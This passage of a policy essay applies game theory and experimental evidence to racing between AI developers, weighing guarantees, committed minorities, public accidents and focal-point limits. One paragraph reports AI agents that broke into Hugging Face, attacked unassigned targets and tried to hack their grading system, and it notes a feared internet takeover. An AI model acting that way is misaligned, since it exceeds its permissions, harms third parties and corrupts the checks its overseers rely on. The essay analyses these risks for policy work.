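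Han and colleagues also warn against slowing every race. When the prize is remote and ordinary income matters more, teams facing a certain range of risks develop safely even though they would earn more on average by taking chances. But this measure of welfare counts only the teams' own earnings, so it is of little use for judging a disaster that harms the public.

### When the race has many rounds

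Developers repeatedly decide how fast to move, and repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives a stricter condition for cooperation than the usual one. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments, reduces the problem to a choice between two strategies: *Always Defect*, which never cooperates, and *Grim*, which cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

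Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Defecting on a cooperator pays 1 + g, and cooperating with a defector pays −ℓ. After each round there is a probability δ of another. Over the whole game:

- Grim earns 1/(1 − δ) against Grim and −ℓ against Always Defect
- Always Defect earns 1 + g against Grim and 0 against Always Defect

Cooperation is an equilibrium if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which means δ ≥ g/(1 + g). For Grim to be the better choice at even odds, its two payoffs must add up to at least as much as those of Always Defect, so 1/(1 − δ) − ℓ ≥ 1 + g. Solving for δ gives the risk-dominance condition:

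δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

Whether cooperation is an equilibrium does not depend on ℓ, the loss from being the only cooperator. In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, ℓ and g, the gain from being the only defector, are both 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least 50%, but it is risk-dominant only when that chance is at least 67%. Skyrms uses 60%, so cooperation in his example is an equilibrium but is not risk-dominant.

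Protection for the lone cooperator reduces ℓ. In the version of the developers' game where racing against a pacer pays 12, repetition makes joint pacing an equilibrium once the chance of another round reaches 29%, but joint pacing is risk-dominant only from 58%. Promising 4 to a developer that paces alone lowers the 58% threshold to 38%. The sponsor would owe the money for one round at most, because a developer that follows Grim stops pacing as soon as its rival races. With repetition, a guarantee can therefore help even in a game that would be a prisoner's dilemma if the developers played it once. This depends on the race having further rounds, which a developer has little reason to count on if it expects the next model to settle the contest.

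### What players do when lone cooperation costs less

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* includes what amounts to a direct test of such protection. In the sixteen stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues gave to students, two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters 60. The payoff for hunting stag alone varied from 10 to 40, and the payoff for hunting hare while the other player hunted stag varied from 25 to 85. These were the shares of stag choices in the fifteenth and last round:

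| Payoff for hare against stag | Lone stag hunter gets 10 | Gets 20 | Gets 30 | Gets 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 45 | 19% | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| 65 | 10% | 20% | 36% | 84% |
| 85 | 9% | 11% | 21% | 50% |

In the games where hare earned 45 points against stag, giving a lone stag hunter 30 more points raised the share of stag choices from 19% to 96%. The belief threshold, which is how likely the other player must be to choose stag before stag becomes the better choice, fell only from 53% to 31%. The promise of 4 in the developers' game would lower the threshold to 33%. In each of the two games with the closest thresholds, 96% of last-round choices were stag.

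The students saw all sixteen games on one screen, which may have drawn their attention to the differences between them. Subjects given a single game cooperated more. In the eight older experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, most subjects also chose stag in the two versions where it was risk-dominant. Both versions had a threshold of 33%.

However, risk dominance predicts the results of individual games and groups poorly. Stag was risk-dominant in the game with payoffs of 45 and 20, but only 40% of choices in the last round were stag. In the game with payoffs of 25 and 10, where stag was also risk-dominant, one group finished above 90% stag and another fell below 20%. Some groups in the older experiments reached 100% stag in games where hare was risk-dominant.

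Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of repeated prisoner's dilemmas pools 2,415 subjects from fifteen papers. Each subject played several repeated games with different partners. This is how often they cooperated in the opening round:

| Repeated game | Cooperation risk-dominant | Cooperation not risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 36% |
| Seventh | 56% | 16% |
| Fifteenth | 63% | 20% |

Experience widened the gap mainly by discouraging cooperation where it was risky. Developers won't get fifteen attempts at the AI race, so the fairest comparison may be the first row, where the gap is only 19 percentage points.

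The level of the threshold helps predict cooperation beyond whether cooperation is risk-dominant. Among games where it was, thresholds 10 percentage points lower were associated with about 9 points more cooperation in the seventh game and 11 in the fifteenth. Where cooperation was not risk-dominant, the effect was less than half as large and statistically weak. A guarantee that lowers a developer's threshold from 71% to 60% might therefore do little to increase cooperation, while one that lowers it below 50% could do much more.

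Even a threshold well below 50% may not be enough. In one setup in the survey, with an 87.5% chance of another round, a player needed to be only 35% sure that the other would cooperate to justify cooperating, yet only about a third of the subjects cooperated in the seventh game. In another setup with the same chance of continuing, the threshold was 5% and 86% cooperated. The one-third figure comes from just twenty people, but it suggests that a threshold of 33% might not be enough to secure cooperation.

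### Who pays, and who can claim

A promise from an outside sponsor has to be credible before anyone slows down. If A thinks there is only a 75% chance that the sponsor will pay, the promise of 4 is worth 3 to A, and the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. Money in a locked account would be more convincing than a politician's assurance, although setting the money aside has a cost even if nobody claims it.

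The racing developer could pay instead. If both developers agree in advance that whoever races against a pacer must hand over 4, each ends up with 4 when only one of them races. The threshold falls to 1/7 because the payment both protects the pacer and penalises the racer. But the developers would need a contract that a court could enforce, and payments between companies based on how fast they develop products may conflict with competition law.

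False claims could make the promise useless. Suppose that A can race in secret, say that it is pacing and collect 4 whenever B races openly. When B races, A then gets 9 from racing and 4 from pacing. The honest developer and the cheat both get the money, so the difference is 5 again and the threshold returns to 5/7. If inspectors catch a share d of false claims and the caught cheats get none of the money, the threshold is (5 − 4d)/(7 − 4d). It is 60% if they catch half and 50% if they catch three quarters. A developer might also be slow for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a failed training run, and describe this as restraint, so a sponsor would need to define pacing before the race began.

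It is less clear whether money can make up for a lost lead. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that slowed down alone lost only 1.5% of its expected profits. For a company worth $500 billion, that would be $7.5 billion, which a government could guarantee. But in that model the slower firm can catch up, and no firm ever wins outright. When a single prize is far larger than all other income, as in the model by Han and colleagues, the compensation has to grow with the prize, and a year's lost revenue would be far too little.

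Money can't compensate for some losses. A company may race because it thinks its rivals would handle powerful AI badly, and a payment wouldn't make their victory safer. A government worried about military inferiority would have to rely on the winner's goodwill for compensation if it lost. Guarantees are therefore better suited to commercial rivals that expect to keep competing than to states that expect a decisive victory.

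### Promises to help a rival

The best-known promise of this type offered help instead of money. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The commitment would let a frontrunner take its time over safety without losing its lead to OpenAI.

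However, the clause protects only a leader that slows down near the end. A developer that slows down early and falls behind moves further from triggering it. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious and work out the terms case by case. And because only OpenAI made the promise, it could not stop a third company from overtaking both.

The commitment has not proved durable either. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included it, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Sam Altman also wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality and that the answer was for no one to have the ring. On that view, helping a single project to finish first would be a mistake even if the project were careful. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and credited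 competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written before the company's 2025 restructuring, listed a cap on shareholders' returns alongside the assistance clause. The cap was meant to weaken the incentive to capture unlimited value. Such a cap reduces the reward for winning but does not help a developer that has lost by holding back.

A profit-sharing pledge would do both. Suppose that, in the disaster model, the winner must give the loser a quarter of the prize, making winning worth 0.75 and losing −0.75. Restraint then becomes an equilibrium at a danger of about 8% instead of 10%, and risk-dominant at 14% instead of 18%. An outside guarantee would have to be twice as large to lower the risk-dominance threshold as much, and could not lower the equilibrium threshold. The pledge also avoids the problem of false claims, because the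 loser gets its share whether it slowed down or raced. However, the winner would have to keep its word when it has the most power to break it.

If a developer slowed down while a rival raced, shared computing power might restore its position better than cash, because the developer could use it to catch up. But catching up means developing capabilities quickly, so a sponsor that released a reserve of chips to the developer would speed up the race. The sponsor could restrict the chips to safety research or to running existing models, but the developer would then recover less of its lead and have less reason to slow down in the first place.

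## Shocks and committed minorities

Developers can also leave a race without any change in payoffs if enough of them slow down at about the same time. Some might slow down by mistake, a few might commit to going slowly whatever their rivals do, or an accident might frighten all of them at once. Game theorists worked out what such mistakes can do in two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica*.

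### Counting the mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which successful strategies spread, but every player has a small chance of doing something else. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players see only part of what others have done, choose the best reply to it and occasionally make a mistake.

A population leaves an equilibrium of this kind only when enough mistakes coincide. If mistakes never stop, that eventually happens at every equilibrium, but some equilibria take more coinciding mistakes to upset than others. The *stochastically stable equilibrium* is the one a population occupies almost all the time in the long run when mistakes are rare but never stop. In a stag hunt where anyone can meet anyone, it is generally the risk-dominant equilibrium.

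Suppose ten developers have the payoffs of the two-developer example, and each earns its average payoff against the group. Every period, each developer chooses its best reply to the share of all ten that paced in the previous period. Pacing is the best reply if that share is at least 5/7 (about 71%), which takes eight developers. Universal racing therefore ends only if at least eight developers pace by mistake in the same period, while universal pacing ends if just three race by mistake, because the remaining seven make up only 70%.

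The promise of 4 to a developer that paces against a racer lowers the threshold to 1/3. Four mistakes are then enough to end universal racing, and it takes seven to end universal pacing. If each developer has a 10% chance per period of doing the opposite of its best reply, the average waits are:

| | Mistakes to leave racing | Average wait | Mistakes to leave pacing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
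| No promise | 8 | 2.7 million periods | 3 | 14 periods |
| Promise of 4 | 4 | 78 periods | 7 | 110,000 periods |

In the long run, the group without the promise spends about 188,000 periods racing for each period of pacing. The group with the promise spends about 1,400 periods pacing for each period of racing. Rarer mistakes make these ratios more extreme. At an error rate of 5%, the group without the promise spends about 7 million periods racing for each period of pacing.

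### Waits longer than the race

If a period is a month and the error rate is 10%, ten developers would take more than 200,000 years on average to make enough mistakes at once to escape from racing. With the promise they would take six and a half years, which could still be longer than the race lasts. If the error rate were 5%, they would take about 80 years even with the promise. Twenty developers with the promise would take about 35 years at the 10% error rate, because seven would have to make a mistake at once.

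Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, but that evolutionary forces may decide the outcome within a realistic time when players interact only with a few neighbours.

A circle of ten developers, each responding only to the two beside it, shows why. With the promise, one pacing neighbour is enough to make pacing the better choice. Two adjacent developers that pace by mistake therefore keep each other pacing and lead the developers on either side to pace too. Without further mistakes, the whole circle paces within four periods. At the 10% error rate, such a pair appears about once every 11 periods, and a larger circle would produce one sooner.

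Without the promise, a developer paces only if both neighbours do, so two adjacent mistakes spread racing around the circle just as quickly. Local interaction speeds the spread of whichever action is risk-dominant, which is racing in the running example.

Experiments give some support to this. In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) had subjects repeatedly play a three-player coordination game. Fixed groups of three quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while subjects who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* reports the same contrast, and finds that the size of the neighbourhood around the circle made no difference in the long run. The leading AI companies are more like the fixed groups, because each competes with all the others. They may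 therefore have a better chance of pacing than players around a circle would, although mistakes alone would take far too long to get them there.

### When some mistakes are likelier than others

The counts above assume that a developer is as likely to stray from pacing as from racing. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) shows that the outcome depends heavily on this assumption. In its example, two players get 8 each if both choose strategy 1 and 6 each if both choose strategy 2. If they choose differently, the player of strategy 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Strategy 2 is risk-dominant, so with equal error rates the population spends almost all its time earning 6.

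But players who already earn 8 have the highest payoff in the game and little reason to experiment, while players who earn 6 might well try strategy 1 in the hope of earning more. If the error rate is ε near the worse equilibrium and ε to the power *a* near the better one, the prediction for a large population reverses when *a* exceeds 3/2. Bergin and Lipman also prove that, for any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes, some choice of small error rates makes the process with mistakes end up arbitrarily close to it.

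The reversal requires a large difference in error rates. If the ten developers make mistakes 10% of the time while racing, pacing becomes the more common state only if they make mistakes less than about 0.15% of the time while pacing. If they made mistakes 1% of the time while pacing, racing would still be favoured by about 300 to 1. If errors near one equilibrium are always a fixed fraction of errors near the other, the original prediction holds in the limit as both become rare.

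Bergin and Lipman argue that nobody can say which mistake rates are reasonable without a model of why people make mistakes. Equal rates could be defended if mistakes were pure noise, but for AI companies the causes plainly differ. A developer might abandon pacing to gain a lead, or abandon racing because it fears what it is building, and there is no reason to expect these to happen equally often.

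The long-run odds describe a population that drifts between equilibria for thousands of years, so they are of little use to about five developers who choose deliberately. The number of developers that must move together is more useful. Suppose each of five developers compares its average payoffs from pacing and from racing against its four rivals. It paces if three of them pace, since 75% is above the threshold of 71%, and races if only two do. Three developers that pace unconditionally would therefore lead the other two to pace. With the promise, two would be enough to lead the other three to pace. This assumes that harm from a racer is averaged over the group. If a single racer can spoil the result for everyone, more developers have to move together.

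### Races on networks

Some developers have more influence than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the competitors from Han and colleagues' race model on networks, where each one races against and copies only those it is linked to. The simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 developers, each either always safe or always unsafe. At each step, one developer compared its total earnings with those of a random neighbour. The higher the neighbour's earnings were relative to its own, the more likely the developer was to copy it.

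On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results barely differed from when everyone competes with everyone. Unsafe development became much rarer on *scale-free* networks, in which a few hubs have far more links than the rest. The drop extended to much of the range where safety is better for the group but imitation normally leads to unsafe development.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected developers permanently safe, one after another. When the prize was close, converting these hubs sharply reduced unsafe development. Converting moderately connected developers reduced it further, but the effect soon levelled off. When the prize was remote, one committed developer in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, made everyone safe in most runs. This was not always an improvement by the model's own standard, under which risk-taking is beneficial in some long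 races.

The hubs are influential partly because the model adds up earnings over all of a developer's links, so a hub looks successful and its neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the advantage of scale-free networks almost disappeared. Frontier companies that all compete with one another also form a network without hubs, so the model offers little reason to expect one committed company to convert the rest. It could be a better guide to the wider industry, where many small firms watch a few large ones.

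### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the effect of committed minorities in groups of people. They recruited 194 subjects online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, subjects met a random partner, and both typed a name for the same pictured face. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Each subject saw only what the partner had typed. Once nearly everyone in a group used the same name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one.

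In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other subjects were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% were. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, one succeeded and the other, with one fewer confederate, failed.

A committed quarter of a group can win over people who gain by matching the majority, because people respond to their own recent experience. A model in which subjects use whichever name was most common among their last twelve partners predicts about 80% of their choices. If 25% of the group is committed, there is a 1.4% chance that at least seven of a subject's last twelve partners belonged to the minority, compared with 0.07% if 15% is committed. Each person who switches after such a run makes the next switch more likely.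 The minority deliberately makes most of the deviations that happen by chance in Young's model.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal. In their supplementary simulations, it takes a minority of 40% to convert players who remember 100 partners. If the new convention is worth twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% can be enough. A player with those payoffs should switch once a third of its partners have switched, and a developer protected by the promise of 4 has the same threshold. By this analogy, the promise would also make a committed minority far more effective.

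If the old convention is worth twice as much, the threshold is two thirds, close to the 71% that developers face without the promise. A minority can still succeed in the simulations, and the researchers expect it to need only marginally more members when players favour the established convention. This is encouraging, but each simulated player can have a thousand interactions, and developers will have fewer. Five developers also can't form a committed minority of 25%, because one developer is 20% of the group and two are 40%.

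The naming experiment also differs from racing in that nobody cared which name won. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021) compares such cases to Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, which took ten minutes on 3 September 1967. Drivers only want to be on the same side as everyone else. Most coordination problems also involve people who disagree about which outcome they want, or who change their minds.

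### Minorities that arise by themselves

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) added both complications. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period, every member chose blue or green and met a random partner. Everyone preferred blue at first, but each member who still did had a 10% chance per period of coming to prefer green. After a while, almost everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched to green.

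Partners who chose different colours incurred a penalty, which was larger for whoever had chosen the rarer colour. The first members to switch therefore lost the most. With a maximum penalty *p* and a gain *b* from choosing one's preferred colour, the tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*. This is the share of others who must have switched before switching becomes the better choice. The researchers' model predicted that societies would almost always change if the threshold was below 35% and would rarely change if it was much above that.

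| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
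| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The researchers' later VoxEU summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, reports ten successes instead of nine in the two conditions that made preferences public.

The developers' threshold of 71% is far above any in this experiment. With the promise, it would fall to 33%, just below the 35% limit under which change was almost certain. The comparison is rough, because that limit depends on how willing people are to go first, and heads of AI companies may be less willing than students who earned about $36. But both this experiment and Centola's simulations suggest that a minority's chance of success depends heavily on how much its followers could lose.

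The early switchers in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues were ordinary participants, not planted confederates. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. Rewarding the earliest switchers produced a group of leaders in every society, but half the societies still failed to change. The leaders needed people slightly less willing to go first to follow them, and the rewards did nothing for those people. A guarantee that covers anyone who slows down while others race would reach these people too.

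Faster news didn't help, and in most societies it led to fewer attempts at change, apparently because would-be leaders quickly saw that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. Members who could set the penalties themselves raised them over time, even though most had come to prefer green, because high penalties discouraged the mismatches that any attempt to switch caused. AI companies could get stuck in the same way if investors and customers, including those who would prefer a slower industry, punish whoever slows down.

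Change was more common in the societies of ten than in the baseline, which is encouraging for an industry with few leading companies. However, Efferson notes that these transitions were slow, with so many mismatches that average earnings were especially low. A slow transition among AI developers would leave the careful ones exposed throughout. Efferson also warns that there may be no tipping point if a population consists of groups that define themselves against each other. One group's commitment can then strengthen the other's resistance. In a related model, *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) finds that the same intervention can tip a population, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and costs. A committed minority of companies known for caution might provoke a backlash from a rival, or a government, that takes pride in speed.

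### An accident that everyone sees

A public accident can change the minds of all developers at once, whereas mistakes and committed minorities start with a few. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading them. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage.

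In September, Amodei gave it as one of two reasons he had decided that AI development had to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In the ten-developer example without the promise, eight independent mistakes coincide about once in 2.7 million periods. If a public accident happens in 1% of periods and each developer then has an 80% chance of pacing, the average wait for eight pacers falls to about 150 periods. With a 50% chance of pacing, the wait is still only about 1,800 periods. The wait is shorter because the accident makes the developers reconsider at the same moment.

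An accident can also change what developers think racing is worth. Suppose it convinces every developer that any race, whoever takes part, will lower everyone's payoff by 2 more than they had thought. In the two-developer game, the payoff then falls from 5 to 3 for racing together, from 8 to 6 for racing alone, and from 0 to −2 for pacing alone. The belief threshold falls from 71% to 56%. A developer that sees a 60% chance of its rival pacing would have raced before the accident and should pace after it. Each developer also knows that its rivals have seen the same news, so it may think them more likely to pace.

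Pacing can continue after the fear fades, but only if enough developers started pacing while it lasted. Once the threshold is back at 71%, each of five developers will keep pacing only if it sees at least three of its four rivals doing so. A scare that led only two developers to pace would have no lasting effect.

An accident at one company may not alarm its rivals, who could blame that company's carelessness and see a chance to get ahead. Amodei anticipated this reaction to one such incident and argued that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them, rather than dismiss it as one company's failure. He also disclosed that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

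It is hard to tell how much the July incident influenced anyone else. The four biggest US labs endorsed a slower pace about two months later, so the incident alone does not seem to have been enough. Endorsing a slower pace is also much less than actually slowing down. Even Amodei changed his mind for two reasons, and one of them, faster AI progress, can encourage racing as well as caution because it raises both the value of a lead and the danger.

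Developers can't and shouldn't arrange accidents, but with little effort they can make sure their rivals hear about the ones that happen. If a company keeps an incident secret, only its own estimate of the danger can change, and its rivals will still expect it to race. Prompt public reports would let smaller incidents have some of the effect of a large one. But the reports might lose their effect if a steady supply of harmless incidents taught developers to ignore them.

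## Agreeing on where the limit lies

Two developers that both want to pace can still race if they disagree about what pacing requires. Suppose A is 90% sure that B wants to slow down, but only 70% sure that B would then settle on the same limit as A. The chance that B matches A's restraint is 63%. If a looser limit at B would hurt A as much as open racing, the 71% threshold from the two-developer example applies, so A races. If A were still 90% sure that B wants to slow down, it would have to be just over 79% sure about the limit before it paced.

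In September 2026, the heads of the leading US AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development but did not agree on how slow it should be. ABC News (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

### How people find the same answer

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can coordinate without talking by choosing a *focal point*, an option they expect each other to choose because it stands out. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails to match a partner they couldn't speak to, and 36 named heads. Others had to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The payoffs give no reason to prefer heads to tails or noon to one o'clock, so a theory based only on payoffs cannot predict these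 choices.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people in such tasks simply give the first answer that comes to mind. One group of 88 people answered questions however they liked. A second group of 90 answered the same questions while trying to match an unknown partner. These were the most common answers:

| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match |
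|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| A flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |

The two main explanations of focal points are level-k reasoning and team reasoning. In *level-k reasoning*, a naive level-0 player picks whatever stands out, and each higher-level player chooses the best reply to the level below. In *team reasoning*, a player asks which rule would serve the pair best if both followed it, and follows it. Team reasoning explains the switch from 7 to 1 more easily. If naive players favour 7, higher-level players also choose 7 because it is the best reply, whereas team reasoners can settle on 1 because two strangers can both find the rule "choose the first number".

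In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran two experiments to distinguish between the explanations. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported a close relative of level-k reasoning, so they concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. If AI developers reason by levels, a limit will attract them only if each expects the others to think of it. If they reason as a team, an unfamiliar limit could work, provided they can all see why it suits the group.

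### When each side prefers a different option

Unlike heads and tails, limits on AI are better for some developers than for others. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008) studied the effect of such differences in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Pairs of subjects chose X or Y without talking and earned money only if they matched. In the first version, both options paid the same. In the others, player 1 earned more if they matched on Y and player 2 earned more if they matched on X, with the difference either small or large.

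| Smaller and larger prize | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents cut the expected rate of matching from 64% to 38%. In all three unequal versions, the players would have matched more often by tossing coins.

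Most players chose the option that favoured their partner when the two prizes differed by ten cents, but the one that favoured themselves when the difference was a dollar or more. Level-k reasoning can explain this reversal. Suppose a player expects a naive partner to go for the partner's own larger prize 52% of the time. If the prizes are $5 and $5.10, giving way earns an average of $2.60 (52% of $5) and insisting earns $2.45 (48% of $5.10). Two players who reason this way both give way, so they fail to coordinate. If the larger prize is $6, insisting earns an average of $2.88, so both insist and again fail to coordinate.

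Schelling had found a milder effect with imaginary money. Matching on heads would give one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails would give the reverse. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people who would get more from heads, and still by 15 of the 22 who would get more from tails. Random pairs of these people would match 58% of the time, compared with 76% for people in the version with equal payoffs.

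The heads of AI companies can talk, so they would notice a mismatch and could try again. But talking doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and the companies can keep racing while they negotiate.

### Four candidate limits

Schelling pointed out that in wartime "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, the most obvious limit on AI development is a complete halt. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Developers that want to pace AI development without halting it need another limit, and none is as obvious.

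| Limit | Does it stand out? | Can outsiders measure it? | Whom does it favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as a round power of ten | Fairly well | Developers with few chips and efficient methods |
| Dangerous capabilities | The danger does, the exact line doesn't | Only with tests and judgement | Followers, since the leader reaches the line first |
| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | Yes, as a round number of days | The dates, but not what staff do with the model | Developers that rely least on their newest model |
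| Speed-up of AI research | Yes, as "twice as fast" | Poorly | Developers that have automated little research |

Compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has the advantage that lawmakers already use it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers that cross the threshold but do not forbid crossing it. Compute's weakness is that better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

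A narrow cap can also shift work to models it doesn't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models because of preliminary evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59% in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. Lifland prefers a cap on all the computing power a company uses for AI research, which would cover this kind of substitution. A uniform cap would require American developers to give up more computing power than Chinese ones, because they have far more of it.

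Capability thresholds track the danger more closely. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. However, someone has to decide when a model has reached the threshold and which safeguards are enough, and Lifland expects these judgements to be contested given the current state of the science. A developer with good safeguards might welcome this rule because it could pass the threshold while its rivals waited.

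A waiting period leaves less to judgement. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise, which covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Rivals could disagree, for example, about whether the first phrase covers a model only slightly better than the last, or whether the second covers safety research that also makes models more useful.

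The wait would set a developer back only a little, which makes it easier to accept but also less effective. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A short wait still has some value as a focal point, because companies that already follow a common rule can lengthen the wait without having to choose a new kind of limit.

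### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic's scaling policy, the document in which it sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models, contains a threshold for the speed-up of AI research. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version of July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- Overall capability progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, or Anthropic expects it to be.
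- The cause is plausibly the automation of research by AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

"Twice" is a good candidate for a focal point because it obviously stands out more than 1.7 or 2.3 times. But Anthropic and its outside assessors had trouble deciding whether the company had reached it.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that inspected Anthropic's internal data, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already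 crossed what METR calls an early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the inspection, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. When METR includes other companies' models, the estimate falls to 1.4.

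The answer also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Suppose a company's pace was 1 before that date, 1.9 just after it and 2.5 today. If the company thinks AI began to contribute much to research before April 2024, its pace has risen by a factor of 2.5 and it has crossed the threshold. If it thinks this happened later, the factor is only 1.3. The choice of capability measure matters too. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures show strong evidence of acceleration.

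Whether the limit has been reached also depends on how much of the acceleration AI must have caused. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet apply, but Anthropic's rule, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, could already be satisfied.

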